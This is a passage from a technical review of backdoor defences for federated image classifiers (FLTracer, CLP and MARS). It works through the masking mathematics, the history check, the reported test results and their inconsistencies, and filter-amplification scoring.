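FLTracer's scores become less informative when several malicious clients make the same change. The following calculation, which is based on a known statistical result, does not come from Zhang and colleagues.

Consider a single coordinate. Suppose that $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious and share one value, while the honest clients share another value at a distance of $\delta$. The average lies $(n-m)\delta/n$ from the malicious value and $m\delta/n$ from the honest one, so the sample variance is

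$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\left[m\left(\frac{n-m}{n}\right)^2 + (n-m)\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2\right]\delta^2 = \frac{m(n-m)}{n(n-1)}\,\delta^2$$

Dividing the squared distances from the average by this variance gives

$$D^2_{\text{malicious}} = \frac{(n-1)(n-m)}{nm}, \qquad D^2_{\text{honest}} = \frac{(n-1)\,m}{n(n-m)}$$

The size of the change, $\delta$, cancels out. With ten clients, a lone attacker has a squared distance of 8.1, and two attackers have 3.6 each. With five attackers, all ten clients have 0.9, so the scores can't distinguish attackers from honest clients.

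Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, derived the same formula after noticing a strange cut-off in data on hard disks. The disks came in groups of 14, and no disk's usage was more than 3.474 standard deviations from its group's average. For $n = 14$ and $m = 1$, the formula gives exactly this limit. They present the formula as a limit for any $m$ outliers, but their proof assumes the outliers are equal. If the outliers differ, the most extreme one can exceed this limit.

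FLTracer uses two components, which makes the problem worse. A Mahalanobis distance equals the largest standardised distance along any single direction, and identical clients have the same value along each direction. The formula is therefore also an upper limit for identical malicious clients when there are two components. The squared distances of ten clients always total 18, so the honest clients' squared distances make up the rest after the malicious clients' are subtracted. The table shows these squared distances.

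| Malicious clients | One component: malicious | One component: honest | Two components: malicious, at most | Two components: honest average, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.10 | 0.10 | 8.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 0.23 | 3.60 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 0.39 | 2.10 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.35 | 0.60 | 1.35 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.70 |

With two components, four identical malicious clients look more normal than the honest clients do on average. In general, this happens once malicious clients make up more than a third of the round, although Zhang and colleagues allow for up to half. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, at least four of the ten will be malicious in about 63% of rounds. Even if only ten of the 100 are malicious, the server will draw two or more of them in about 26% of rounds.

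Chamness and Traylor recommend larger samples, which help when the number of outliers is fixed. Larger samples help little against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the clients, because the number of malicious clients grows with the sample. If that share is 20%, the squared distance rises only from 3.6 with ten clients to 3.96 with 100.

This is a worst case, since malicious clients that train on different data will not produce identical kernels. Identical updates are also easy to find by comparing clients in pairs. In DBA, each malicious client trains on a different piece of the trigger, so their changes may differ enough for each client to stand out on its own.

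### What TSim may still recover

TSim can partly compensate for the shrinking gap because correlation depends on the pattern of the scores, not on their size. With one component and two identical malicious clients among ten, the malicious clients' distance is 1.90 and the honest clients' is 0.47 in the kernels that the malicious clients change. In all other kernels, a client's distance is about 0.95. The malicious clients' scores rise where the median falls, so TSim would be strongly negative, as with one attacker. With four malicious clients, the distances are 1.16 and 0.77, so the pattern is still reversed, but ordinary variation between clients can hide it more easily. With five, the two groups' distances are equal.

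With two components, the contrast disappears at about a third. Four identical malicious clients can also set the median, since they contribute four of the ten scores at each position. Their shared score is the median whenever two, three or four of the six honest clients score below them. TSim then compares the malicious clients with their own pattern and may rate them as typical.

### Measuring the spread without the outliers

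Statisticians call the underlying problem masking, because outliers distort the measure of spread and so hide themselves or one another. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) gives the example of animals' body and brain weights, where three dinosaurs with heavy bodies and light brains stretch the normal range so much that their own Mahalanobis distances are not very high.

One remedy is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), an established method reviewed in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017). It computes the average and covariance matrix from the most compact subset containing at least half of the points. In the paper's example with two chemical measurements of 59 wines, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance showed three mild outliers, while the MCD version clearly showed eight.

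FLTracer's server could use the MCD in its third step, but ten clients are barely enough. According to Hubert and colleagues' formulas, with ten points and two components the method withstands three arbitrary outliers, but four can make its estimate useless. They also recommend more than five points per component, which means at least 11 clients. The server would also need a robust form of PCA, since outliers can distort the choice of components. It would have to run both methods at more than a million positions per round. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) addresses masking differently, by replacing the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data points, and updating its estimates as each new point arrives.

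Robust estimates would not show whether an outlier is malicious. Honest clients with unusual data can also mask one another, so removing the masking would raise their scores too.

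## FLTracer's check against each client's past, and its test results

An honest client with rare data can have the same low task similarity (TSim) as an attacker, so FLTracer also compares each candidate's scores with its past scores. Zhang and colleagues expect an honest client's data to stay the same or change slowly. A typical backdoor attacker trains normally until the model has converged and then suddenly adds images with a trigger, which should make its scores jump. The server skips this check for clients with a TSim near −1 in any layer and excludes them outright.

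### Domain distance

The server measures change by domain distance (DDist). For each client and layer it keeps a set of reference scores, which are the client's kernel scores averaged over a few earlier rounds. DDist is the average difference between the current scores and the reference scores:

$$\text{DDist}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(A_{i,j}^{t} - A_{i,j}^{r}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of kernels in the layer, $A_{i,j}^{t}$ is client $i$'s current score for kernel $j$, and $A_{i,j}^{r}$ is the reference score.

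Suppose a layer has four kernels, and two clients both have reference scores of (0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6). Client one now scores (0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8), so its DDist is 0.15. Client two now scores (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3), so its DDist is 0. Yet client two's scores moved more, by 0.2 on average compared with 0.15 for client one. The differences keep their signs, so rises and falls cancel. Using absolute or squared differences would avoid this.

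DDist is the layer's current average score minus its average score in the reference. It reduces the 262,144 scores in a late ResNet-18 layer to one number. DDist measures only the change in a layer's average, which TSim leaves out, so the two measures complement each other only if an attack affects both. If a candidate's pattern of scores reverses but its average stays the same, its DDist is zero.

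In an ordinary attack by one client, the cancellation is probably only partial. The attacker's scores should rise in the kernels it changes and stay roughly the same elsewhere. If the attacker's distance rises from 1.3 to 2.8 in a tenth of the kernels, the layer's average rises by 0.15.

A bigger problem is that a client's scores depend on the other clients in the round. Because the squared distances at each position have a fixed total, a lone attacker with very high scores lowers the honest clients' scores, even though their data have not changed. If four of ten clients are attackers and make identical changes, their scores will probably fall too, which would make their DDist negative.

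*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) treats the malicious share of participants as varying from round to round. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, about 33% of rounds include no malicious client and about 41% include exactly one. An honest client's DDist can therefore vary for reasons unrelated to the client.

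### Predicting the next value

FLTracer does not apply a fixed limit to DDist. It predicts each client's next value and looks at the error, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity such as a vehicle's position. A Kalman filter predicts the next state from the last one, then corrects its estimate when a new measurement arrives. The prediction in FLTracer is

$$\hat{D}_i^{t} = F_i^1 D_i^{t-1} + F_i^2\, D(G)_i^{t-1} + H_i \circ \Omega_i + W_i$$

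where $D_i$ lists the client's DDist values, one per layer, and $D(G)_i$ lists the corresponding values for the global model. The matrices $F_i^1$ and $F_i^2$ determine how much each earlier value counts. $\Omega_i$ represents the client's data, $H_i$ scales its effect entry by entry, and $W_i$ stands for noise. (The printed equation has the global model itself in the second term, but millions of weights do not fit there, and the definition of the state uses distances.) Zhang and colleagues do not explain how the server scores the global model's kernels to obtain these distances.

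The server fits the parameters for each client with a one-layer neural network, using three rounds of data, which is too little to determine them. ResNet-18 has 17 main convolutional layers, so the prediction for one layer has 17 weights on $F_i^1$, 17 on $F_i^2$ and a constant, or 35 unknowns. Three rounds contain only two steps from one round to the next, so infinitely many sets of parameters would fit the data exactly and give different predictions for the fourth round. Even if each layer depended only on its own past and the global model's value for the same layer, there would be three unknowns and only two steps to fit them to.

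Later measurements could improve the fit. The paper's equations do not include the correction step, but the published code may, because it uses a Kalman filter library and has a setting for when to update the filter. For clients whose data change gradually, the server updates $\Omega_i$ each round and keeps the other parameters fixed.

*STAR-FL* (2026), a later method, uses a much simpler predictor. It predicts a client's update from a moving average of that client's past updates, with one decay parameter that sets how much the past counts. The server compares the predictions with the actual updates by cosine similarity, groups the clients by the results and flags the smaller group. In *STAR-FL*'s tests, the attackers poisoned their data in every third round, so their behaviour kept changing. FLTracer's main tests include no attack of this kind.

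### Four conditions for a sudden change

For each layer, the server subtracts the predicted DDist from the actual one. Zhang and colleagues list four conditions that indicate an attack:

- The error rises from the first layer to the last.
- The size of that rise is an outlier among the clients, by the median absolute deviation (MAD) rule with a threshold of 2.5.
- The error in any single layer is an outlier by the same rule.
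- The average error over all layers is above zero.

FLTracer's text does not say how the conditions combine. In its pseudocode, a candidate must meet the first condition and at least one of the other three. The table shows four candidates in a four-layer network and leaves out the two MAD conditions.

| Candidate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
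| J | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.095 | Malicious |
| K | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.095 | Cleared: error falls with depth |
| L | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | Malicious |
| M | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.1625 | Cleared: average below zero |

J and K changed by the same amount, but only J is malicious under the rules, which are based on the assumption that a backdoor changes the deep layers most. L is still malicious even though it behaved almost exactly as predicted.

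L's result shows that the first and fourth conditions check only the sign of a value, not its size. If an honest candidate's errors scatter evenly and independently around zero, the error has a 50% chance of rising from the first layer to the last and, independently, a 50% chance of averaging above zero. A quarter of such candidates would therefore meet both conditions by chance. This makes the history check a weak filter for honest candidates unless their errors tend to be negative, which could happen when an attacker in the same round pushes their scores down.

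The pseudocode also contains a mistake. Whenever a client meets the conditions, the printed instruction removes every other client from the list of candidates for exclusion. If two candidates met the conditions, the list would end up empty and the server would exclude neither. If none did, the list would stay unchanged and the server would exclude every candidate on it. Zhang and colleagues presumably meant to keep on the list exactly the candidates that meet the conditions.

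### Clients with a short history

When the server draws ten of 100 clients at random each round, each client takes part in one round in ten on average, so collecting three rounds of its updates takes about 30 rounds. After 30 rounds, about 41% of clients have taken part fewer than three times, and after 60 rounds, about 5% have. With 10,000 clients and ten drawn per round, collecting three rounds of updates from a client takes 3,000 rounds on average.

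The equations also require the client's value from the previous round, but a client selected in one round has only a 10% chance of having taken part in the round before. The server could instead use the client's latest value, which would be about ten rounds old on average. Zhang and colleagues criticise two earlier methods, FLDetector and FedRecover, for assuming that every client takes part in every round, but they do not say how FLTracer fills the gaps. Their published code reads the reference updates from a separate folder that the user supplies.

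According to *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), FLDetector estimates each client's update from the past few rounds and removes clients whose updates deviate too far from the estimate. A false alarm therefore does more harm in FLDetector than in FLTracer, where a detection applies to a single round.

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023), which also compares clients with their past, suggests storing each client's last model. If that model is too old, or if the client has never taken part, the server uses the latest global model as the reference. For attacks that begin in the first round, FLTracer falls back on excluding every candidate without checking its history. A server could apply the same rule to newcomers, but honest newcomers with unusual data would then lose the protection the history check is supposed to give them.

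*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) argues more generally against relying on each client's history. Its theorem assumes that every client takes part in each round with the same probability and that malicious clients add a constant bias to their updates. Under these assumptions, if the expected number of observations per client is far below what a statistical test needs, no detector that judges clients one at a time can find the bias reliably.

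The theorem does not rule out FLTracer's approach, because FLTracer looks for a sudden change rather than a constant bias, and a large jump may be visible in a single round. But the server still needs enough earlier rounds to know what is normal for the client, and if the client rarely participates, the server may never have them.

The main tests avoided this problem. On CIFAR-10, the malicious clients behaved normally until they began attacking in round 200, when clients had taken part about 20 times on average.

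### Backdoor tests with non-IID data

Across the 24 combinations of attack, dataset and network with non-IID data, FLTracer had an average true positive rate (TPR) of 99.13% and an average false positive rate (FPR) of 2.29%. For the 15 combinations with convolutional networks, the averages were 99.17% and 2.39%. The table gives the TPR and FPR for each of the 15.

| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, traffic signs |
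|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, patch | 100% / 2.33% | 99% / 3.89% | 100% / 0.00% |
| BadNets, noise over the whole image | 100% / 3.89% | 98% / 2.56% | 100% / 0.00% |
| DBA | 100% / 2.13% | 100% / 0.11% | 99.5% / 0.13% |
| Blind | 99% / 6.78% | 93% / 5.56% | 100% / 0.00% |
| Feature replacement | 100% / 4.78% | 99% / 3.44% | 100% / 0.22% |

The other nine combinations used networks without convolution kernels, so they don't test kernel scores. With IID data, the averages for the same 15 convolutional combinations were 99.93% and 0.02%.

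Zhang and colleagues give slightly worse overall figures in their abstract, a TPR of 96.88% and an FPR of 2.67%. These figures also include 33 tests of attacks that try to make the whole model worse. They write that FLTracer stopped backdoors in all 25 settings, but their table lists only 24.

Even the lowest TPR in the table, 93%, was enough to stop the backdoor. The attacks needed 36 rounds on average to reach a 90% success rate, but at that TPR only about seven malicious updates get through in 100 rounds.

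Nearly all the rates in the table fit a design of 100 rounds, each with one malicious client and nine honest ones, or two and eight for DBA. For example, an FPR of 2.33% is 21 of 900 honest updates. With random client selection, the number of malicious clients would have varied from round to round. A lone attacker is the easiest case for FLTracer's kernel scores, because no other malicious update can mask it.

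A separate test on ResNet-18 varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%. Zhang and colleagues report that FLTracer remained robust against BadNets throughout and gave more stable protection than DnC against feature replacement. This is evidence against the worst case, in which four identical attackers among ten clients look more normal than the honest ones. The attackers in the test had different data, so their kernels probably differed enough to stand out. But Zhang and colleagues report only the model's accuracy and the attack success rate for this test, so we can't tell how many honest clients the server excluded.

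The malicious clients also trained with different settings, making four passes over their data at half the usual learning rate, while honest clients made two passes. If the malicious clients used the ordinary settings before round 200, their settings and data changed at the same time, and part of the jump in their scores may come from the new settings.

### More uneven data and changing data

When each client had images of only one class, FLTracer caught 94% of malicious clients in the BadNets patch test and flagged 7.67% of honest ones. At $d = 5$, where the data are fairly even, it caught all malicious clients and flagged no honest ones. The drop in the one-class case is modest, given that training on a single class can make honest clients look unusual too.

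At $d = 0.5$, two tables in the preprint contradict each other. In the main results, FLTracer has an FPR of 2.33% and DnC 0.22%, but in the table comparing degrees of unevenness, the two figures are swapped. The main results are probably right, because FLTracer's FPR is also 2.33% in the ablation study, which tests the system with parts removed. If so, DnC did better than FLTracer here, with the same TPR of 100% and a lower FPR, contrary to the claim that FLTracer did best at every degree of unevenness. Zhang and colleagues published the journal version in 2024.

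Another experiment used driving images to test gradual change in the clients' data. All clients trained on daytime images for 200 rounds, then added dusk images, and added night images 100 rounds later. The attack began when the clients added the dusk images. FLTracer prevented the backdoor, and the model did about as well as one trained without an attack.

This supports updating the prediction as data change, but the network was a transformer, for which FLTracer computes one score per block instead of one per kernel. The clients also changed together. A single honest client whose data change abruptly is a harder case, and Zhang and colleagues accept that FLTracer will exclude it. For example, a user might photograph mostly pets for months and then go on a hiking holiday. The server could not tell this change from the start of an attack.

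Zhang and colleagues also combined FLTracer with differential privacy, which limits the size of each update and adds random noise to it. When the noise was the only defense, attackers could overcome it, for instance by training longer. With FLTracer added, the attack success rate was about 10%, so the backdoor did not work.

### False alarms without an attack

When nobody attacked, FLTracer flagged 8% of honest clients with non-IID data and 4.5% with IID data. The table shows how often each of its four features raised an alarm.

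| Feature | FPR, non-IID | FPR, IID |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the update's values | 1.80% | 0.20% |
| Ranks of the values | 3.30% | 3.80% |
| Classification layer | 3.00% | 0.60% |
| Kernel scores | 1.70% | 1.00% |
| All four together | 8.00% | 4.50% |

The kernel scores, which include TSim and the history check, caused the fewest alarms with non-IID data. The four rates add up to 9.8%, so the features mostly flagged different clients. With ten clients per round and an FPR of 8%, the server excludes an honest client in about four rounds out of five if it excludes at most one per round.

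Excluding these clients did not lower the model's accuracy, which was 84.65% with FLTracer and 84.38% without it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slight gain to removing clients with extremely unusual data. The gain is smaller than the usual variation in accuracy during training, so it may be due to chance. Accuracy could also have fallen on a class that only a few clients have without lowering the average.

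Oddly, FLTracer raised more false alarms without an attack than in most of the tests with one. In the traffic-sign test with the BadNets patch, it flagged none of the 900 honest updates. The server should have applied the MAD rule to three features of each update, or 2,700 values in total. If honest values follow a normal distribution, about 33 of the 2,700 would exceed the threshold of 2.5 by chance.

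The thresholds may have been higher in the backdoor tests. Zhang and colleagues describe the defaults in their published code as 2.5, 3.0 or higher and provide a separate configuration file for each kind of attack. The honest values may also have had shorter tails than a normal distribution. If the thresholds were higher, a server that does not know which attack to expect would raise more false alarms than the main results suggest, and 8% would be the better estimate.

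### What each check contributes

In the ablation study, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives the TPR and FPR.

| Version | BadNets, patch | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% / 2.33% | 99% / 6.78% |
| Without the three non-kernel features | 100% / 2.33% | 99% / 6.78% |
| Without TSim | 97% / 11.00% | 93% / 13.90% |
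| Without the history check | 100% / 0.78% | 100% / 14.70% |

Removing the signs, ranks and classification layer did not change detection of these two backdoors, so it depended entirely on the kernel scores. The removed features matter for other attacks, such as sign-flipping, in which a malicious client reverses the sign of its whole update. Without them, the TPR against sign-flipping fell from 82.5% to 14%.

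The identical rates also make the thresholds harder to explain. In these tests, the three features flagged no honest clients beyond those the kernel scores had already flagged, whereas without an attack each feature flagged between 1.8% and 3.3% of honest clients.

Without TSim, only the history check uses the kernel scores, presumably on all clients instead of just the candidates. It still caught 97% and 93% of the attackers, so a sudden change in a client's average score does help identify attackers in these tests. But it also flagged 11% and 13.9% of honest clients. TSim is better at telling attackers from honest clients.

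Removing the history check raised the FPR under the Blind attack from 6.78% to 14.70%, so the check had spared about 71 of the 900 honest updates from being flagged, as Zhang and colleagues designed it to do. Under BadNets, however, removing the check lowered the FPR from 2.33% to 0.78%, so including it had added 14 false alarms.

The second result should be impossible if the system works as described. The history check only decides which candidates to clear, so adding it cannot increase the number of flagged clients. Perhaps the server cleared all candidates when the check was missing and excluded only clients with a TSim near −1. That would explain the lower FPR with BadNets, but then the FPR with Blind could not have risen.

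Random differences between training runs probably don't explain these results, because several rates stayed exactly the same when a part was missing. This suggests the researchers applied every version to the same saved updates, as their published code does. The history check may be able to flag clients that TSim has not selected as candidates. That would explain both results, but it does not match the pseudocode.

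Zhang and colleagues conclude that both checks raise the TPR and lower the FPR for backdoors. Their figures support this for TSim, but the history check did not raise the TPR for either attack. With Blind, the full system missed one attacker that the version without the history check caught. The check reduced false alarms for only one of the two attacks, so it is uncertain whether it does so in general.

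### Running time

FLTracer took an average of 8.68 seconds per round for backdoor attacks on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, while Multi-Krum, FLAME and DnC took 1.2 to 5.51 seconds. ResNet-18 has 1.22 million kernel positions and VGG16 has about 1.63 million, so VGG16 would take roughly a third longer if the time grows in proportion. A few seconds matter little when clients need minutes to train and upload their models.

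Zhang and colleagues argue that FLTracer saves time overall because it excludes fewer honest clients. In their example with BadNets, FLTracer took 37 rounds to reach the accuracy that DnC reached in 100. If the example uses ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, as the time measurements do, the exclusion of honest clients cannot explain why DnC was slower. In the main results for that setup, DnC also caught every attacker and excluded fewer honest clients than FLTracer.

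### Attackers who know the method

Zhang and colleagues also tested backdoor attackers who knew how FLTracer works and tried to avoid particular checks. Their attacks succeeded about 9% to 27% of the time, and a rate of about 10% means the backdoor doesn't work.

| What the attacker tried to avoid | Attack success rate | Loss of accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| TSim and the history check | 9.48% | 1.31 points |
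| TSim | 27.09% | 0.52 points |
| The history check | 13.99% | 2.41 points |
| Several checks at once | 10.31% | 2.17 points |

The attacker who tried to avoid TSim did best, with a rate of 27%. That is far below the 90% or more that undefended attacks usually reached, but well above 10%, so some of the backdoor survived. The test lasted 100 rounds of training, and a persistent attacker could continue for longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that avoiding several checks at once weakens an attack because the attacker can change fewer weights, and the last row's result is consistent with this.

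The attacker in the third row left the server without a clean history to compare against, so FLTracer fell back to excluding every candidate. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many honest clients this excluded, but the version without a history check flagged 14.7% of honest clients in the test with Blind.

All these tests used one network and one dataset, and the people who designed the defence also designed the attacks. None of the tests included a backdoor that builds up gradually, even though FLTracer is designed to tolerate gradual change so that honest clients can collect new kinds of data.

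## Scoring filters by how strongly they can amplify a signal

FLTracer compares a client's kernels with those of other clients and with the client's own earlier kernels, so an attacker who imitates honest clients closely enough may pass both comparisons. A different approach scores each filter by how strongly it can amplify its input, which the server can calculate from a single model's weights. The reasoning is that a trigger changes the output greatly by changing the image only slightly, so some part of the network must amplify that small change.

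*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), which repairs a single trained model by removing the highest-scoring filters and needs no images. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to federated learning, where the server uses each client's highest scores to decide which clients to exclude.

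### A filter as a matrix

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. If the constant is 5, an input change of length 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.5. For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, it equals the matrix's largest singular value:

$$\sigma(W) = \max_{z \neq 0} \frac{\|Wz\|}{\|z\|}$$

Between layers, ResNet-18 applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and cannot enlarge a change. Multiplying the constants of successive layers therefore gives an upper limit on the amplification from the image to output channel $k$ of layer $l$:

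$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \sigma(W_k^{(l)}) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)})$$

Here $W_k^{(l)}$ holds the weights of filter $k$. The product over the earlier layers is the same for every filter in the layer, so Zheng and colleagues leave it out and compare only the filters' own values.

A filter's score is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which has one row per kernel and one column per position within the kernel. For example, a filter with 512 kernels of size 3 × 3 has a 512 × 9 matrix.

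This shortcut avoids using the exact matrix for a convolution, which has a row for every output value and a column for every input value and so takes too much time and memory, but it gives a different number. At one position in the image, a filter's strongest response to an input vector of length 1 equals the length of its weight vector. The largest singular value is the filter's strongest response to such an input when every channel must have the same spatial pattern, differing only in strength.

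Suppose two filters each have two kernels with two weights. The first has kernels (3, 0) and (3, 0), and the second has (3, 0) and (0, 3). The weights of each filter have a Euclidean norm of 4.24, but the largest singular value is 4.24 for the first filter and 3 for the second. A filter scores highest when its weights are large and its kernels share one pattern.

With this shortcut, the score is no longer an upper limit on amplification over the whole image, because each input value affects up to nine output positions. For example, a single 3 by 3 kernel whose weights are all 1 has a score of 3, but it turns a uniform grid of ones into nines everywhere except at the border. Zheng and colleagues present the shortcut as an approximation that works acceptably in their experiments. It doesn't harm the ranking within a layer if it affects all filters about equally.

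### Batch normalisation

In ResNet-18, a step called batch normalisation follows each convolutional layer and rescales every channel separately. It subtracts the channel's average $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $s$, multiplies by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant $\beta$:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{s} + \beta$$

Subtracting and adding constants does not affect how much a change grows, so only $\gamma/s$ matters. Zheng and colleagues multiply the filter's weights by this factor before calculating the score. If a filter scores 1.5 on its own, with $\gamma = 1.2$ and $s = 0.3$, its score after this multiplication is 1.5 × 1.2 / 0.3 = 6.

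The weights alone can be misleading. If a filter's weights all become ten times larger, $s$ does too, so the channel's output and the merged score stay the same. MARS, however, scores convolutional and batch normalisation layers separately, so both of its scores would change.

### Removing the strongest filters

To test whether high scores are linked to backdoors, Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger. They measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger to test images. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of these had abnormally high scores.

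CLP sets all of a filter's weights to zero if its score is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean. Suppose a layer has eight filters with scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 3.0. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.67. At $u = 2$ the threshold is 2.59, so CLP removes the last filter. At $u = 3$ the threshold is 3.26, so CLP removes none of them.

CLP could never remove a filter from this layer at $u = 3$, because no value among eight can be more than $\sqrt{7} = 2.65$ standard deviations above the mean. ResNet-18's layers have 64 to 512 filters, so one strong filter will stand out, but CLP can still miss a group. If seven of 64 filters share a high score and the other 57 share a lower one, the seven are 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, however strong they are. At $u = 3$, CLP misses any such group that makes up a tenth or more of the layer.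 The median absolute deviation would be safer. It is 0.1 in the example with eight filters, which puts the score of 3.0 at 20 deviations above the median.

CLP nevertheless worked well against ordinary backdoors. Zheng and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 against seven attacks on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 ($u = 3$) and Tiny-ImageNet ($u = 5$).

| Dataset | Attack success rate, before | Attack success rate, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
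|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.72% | 2.81% | 94.03% | 93.36% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 97.47% | 1.89% | 63.43% | 62.39% |

The hardest attack generates a different trigger for each image. After pruning, it still succeeded 9.88% of the time on CIFAR-10, so part of the backdoor survived. A clean model would score close to zero, because the rate excludes images from the attacker's target class.

Choosing $u$ is harder than it looks from these averages. The best value for VGG16 was about 9, which does not work for other networks. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 as a general choice. The margin was narrowest for an attack that poisons images without changing their labels, perhaps because its filters had less extreme scores. A defender without the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they can't tune $u$ to the attack.

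Pruning also removes filters that the model needs for its normal task. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin et al., 2025) addresses this by blending the pruned model with the backdoored original, and reports better results than earlier methods that need no data.

### From one model to many clients

Wan and colleagues define backdoor energy as how much the trigger changes a filter's output. The server cannot measure this because it has neither the trigger nor the clients' images, so they use its Lipschitz upper bound instead and, like Zheng and colleagues, keep only the factor contributed by the filter itself. The resulting score measures how strongly the filter can amplify a signal, which filters in honest models can also do.

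The substitution is less well justified in MARS than in CLP. A filter with a high upper limit on amplification may barely respond to the trigger. The omitted factor is constant only within one layer of one model, but MARS compares different clients and combines scores from different layers. The theorem motivates the score but does not prove that backdoored models score higher than honest ones.

In each round, the server takes four steps:

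1. It calculates the scores for the convolutional and batch normalisation layers of every client's model.
2. It keeps the highest 5% in each layer and joins them into one list per client. ResNet-18's 17 main convolutional layers have 3,904 filters, so they contribute about 195 scores.
3. It divides the clients into two groups with similar lists, using a version of k-means, a standard clustering method.
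4. If the average lists of the two groups are less than 0.03 apart, it accepts everyone. Otherwise it accepts only the group with the lower scores.

Unlike FLTracer, which compares kernels at the same position, MARS ignores where in the network a high score occurs. Wan and colleagues expect malicious clients to strengthen different filters because each trains on its own data, so they compare two clients' lists of scores using the Wasserstein distance. For lists of equal length, this is the average absolute difference between corresponding entries after both lists are sorted.

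In one example, two malicious clients have the lists (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2), and an honest client has (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). By straight-line distance, the first malicious client is closer to the honest one (5.48) than to the other malicious one (6.16). By Wasserstein distance, the two malicious clients are 0.4 apart, and the first is 2.0 from the honest client. In a test on CIFAR-10, the server caught 35% of malicious clients and flagged 51.25% of honest ones when it used straight-line distance. With Wasserstein distance, it caught all the malicious clients and flagged no honest ones.

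MARS does not need an honest majority because the server keeps the lower-scoring group regardless of its size. When Wan and colleagues raised the share of attackers to 95%, the server still flagged every attacker and no honest clients.

### MARS's test results

The main tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Each round, the server drew 20 clients, including exactly four malicious ones. Wan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with data spread fairly evenly across clients ($d = 0.9$).

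The experiments used three attacks: model replacement, CerP and 3DFed. In CerP, the attacker adjusts the trigger during training and keeps the malicious models close to honest ones. 3DFed adds noise to make malicious updates less alike and sends decoy models to divert the server's defense. It also plants a signal in the model that shows the attacker whether the server accepted the attacker's earlier updates.

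The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, with the TPR and FPR in brackets where the defence excludes clients. These success rates include images from the attacker's class, so about 10% again means the backdoor doesn't work.

| Defence | Model replacement | CerP | 3DFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.68% | 93.70% | 96.76% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.69% (100% / 0%) | 10.01% (100% / 0%) | 97.27% (0% / 25%) |
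| FLAME | 8.74% (100% / 31.25%) | 10.59% (100% / 31.25%) | 97.50% (2.5% / 55.63%) |
| CLP on every client's model | 10.88% | 11.00% | 7.55% |
| MARS | 9.40% (100% / 0%) | 10.03% (100% / 0%) | 9.86% (100% / 0%) |

Multi-Krum did as well as MARS against the first two attacks, partly because the number of attackers per round was fixed. The main evidence for MARS is therefore its result against the third attack, 3DFed, which defeated nearly all the other defences on CIFAR-10. The exception was CLP, but it pruned every client's model, which reduced accuracy to between 69% and 79%, while MARS kept it at about 85%. Amplification scores seem more useful for choosing between clients than for repairing each client's model.

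The perfect detection rates probably come from few observations. Nearly all the TPRs in the comparison are multiples of 2.5%, and nearly all the FPRs are multiples of 0.625%. This fits ten rounds with a total of 40 malicious and 160 honest updates. Even if the updates were independent, catching all 40 malicious updates would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

MARS also worked on more uneven data. Against 3DFed on CIFAR-10, it caught every malicious client and flagged no honest ones at $d = 0.2$, $0.5$, $0.9$ and $10$. On ImageNet, Wan and colleagues tested only the model replacement attack. After 50 rounds, the attack success rate was 0.12% with MARS and 98.54% without a defence.

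The default threshold for accepting every client is 0.03, the lowest tested value that caused no false alarms when there was no attack. A threshold of 0.02 made the server flag 8.18% of honest clients, and 0.01 made it flag 42.73%. During a 3DFed attack, the server caught every malicious client at all tested thresholds up to 1, so a higher default such as 0.1 would have been safer in these tests.

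### Does a trigger need strong filters?

Ordinary backdoors seem to depend on a few strong filters. CLP removes most of their effect by pruning the highest-scoring filters, with little loss of accuracy. MARS also works best when it uses only the highest scores in each layer. Against 3DFed, it detected all malicious clients when it used the top 10% of scores or fewer, but only 77.42% of them when it used all scores. Neither result shows that a backdoor must depend on a few strong filters.

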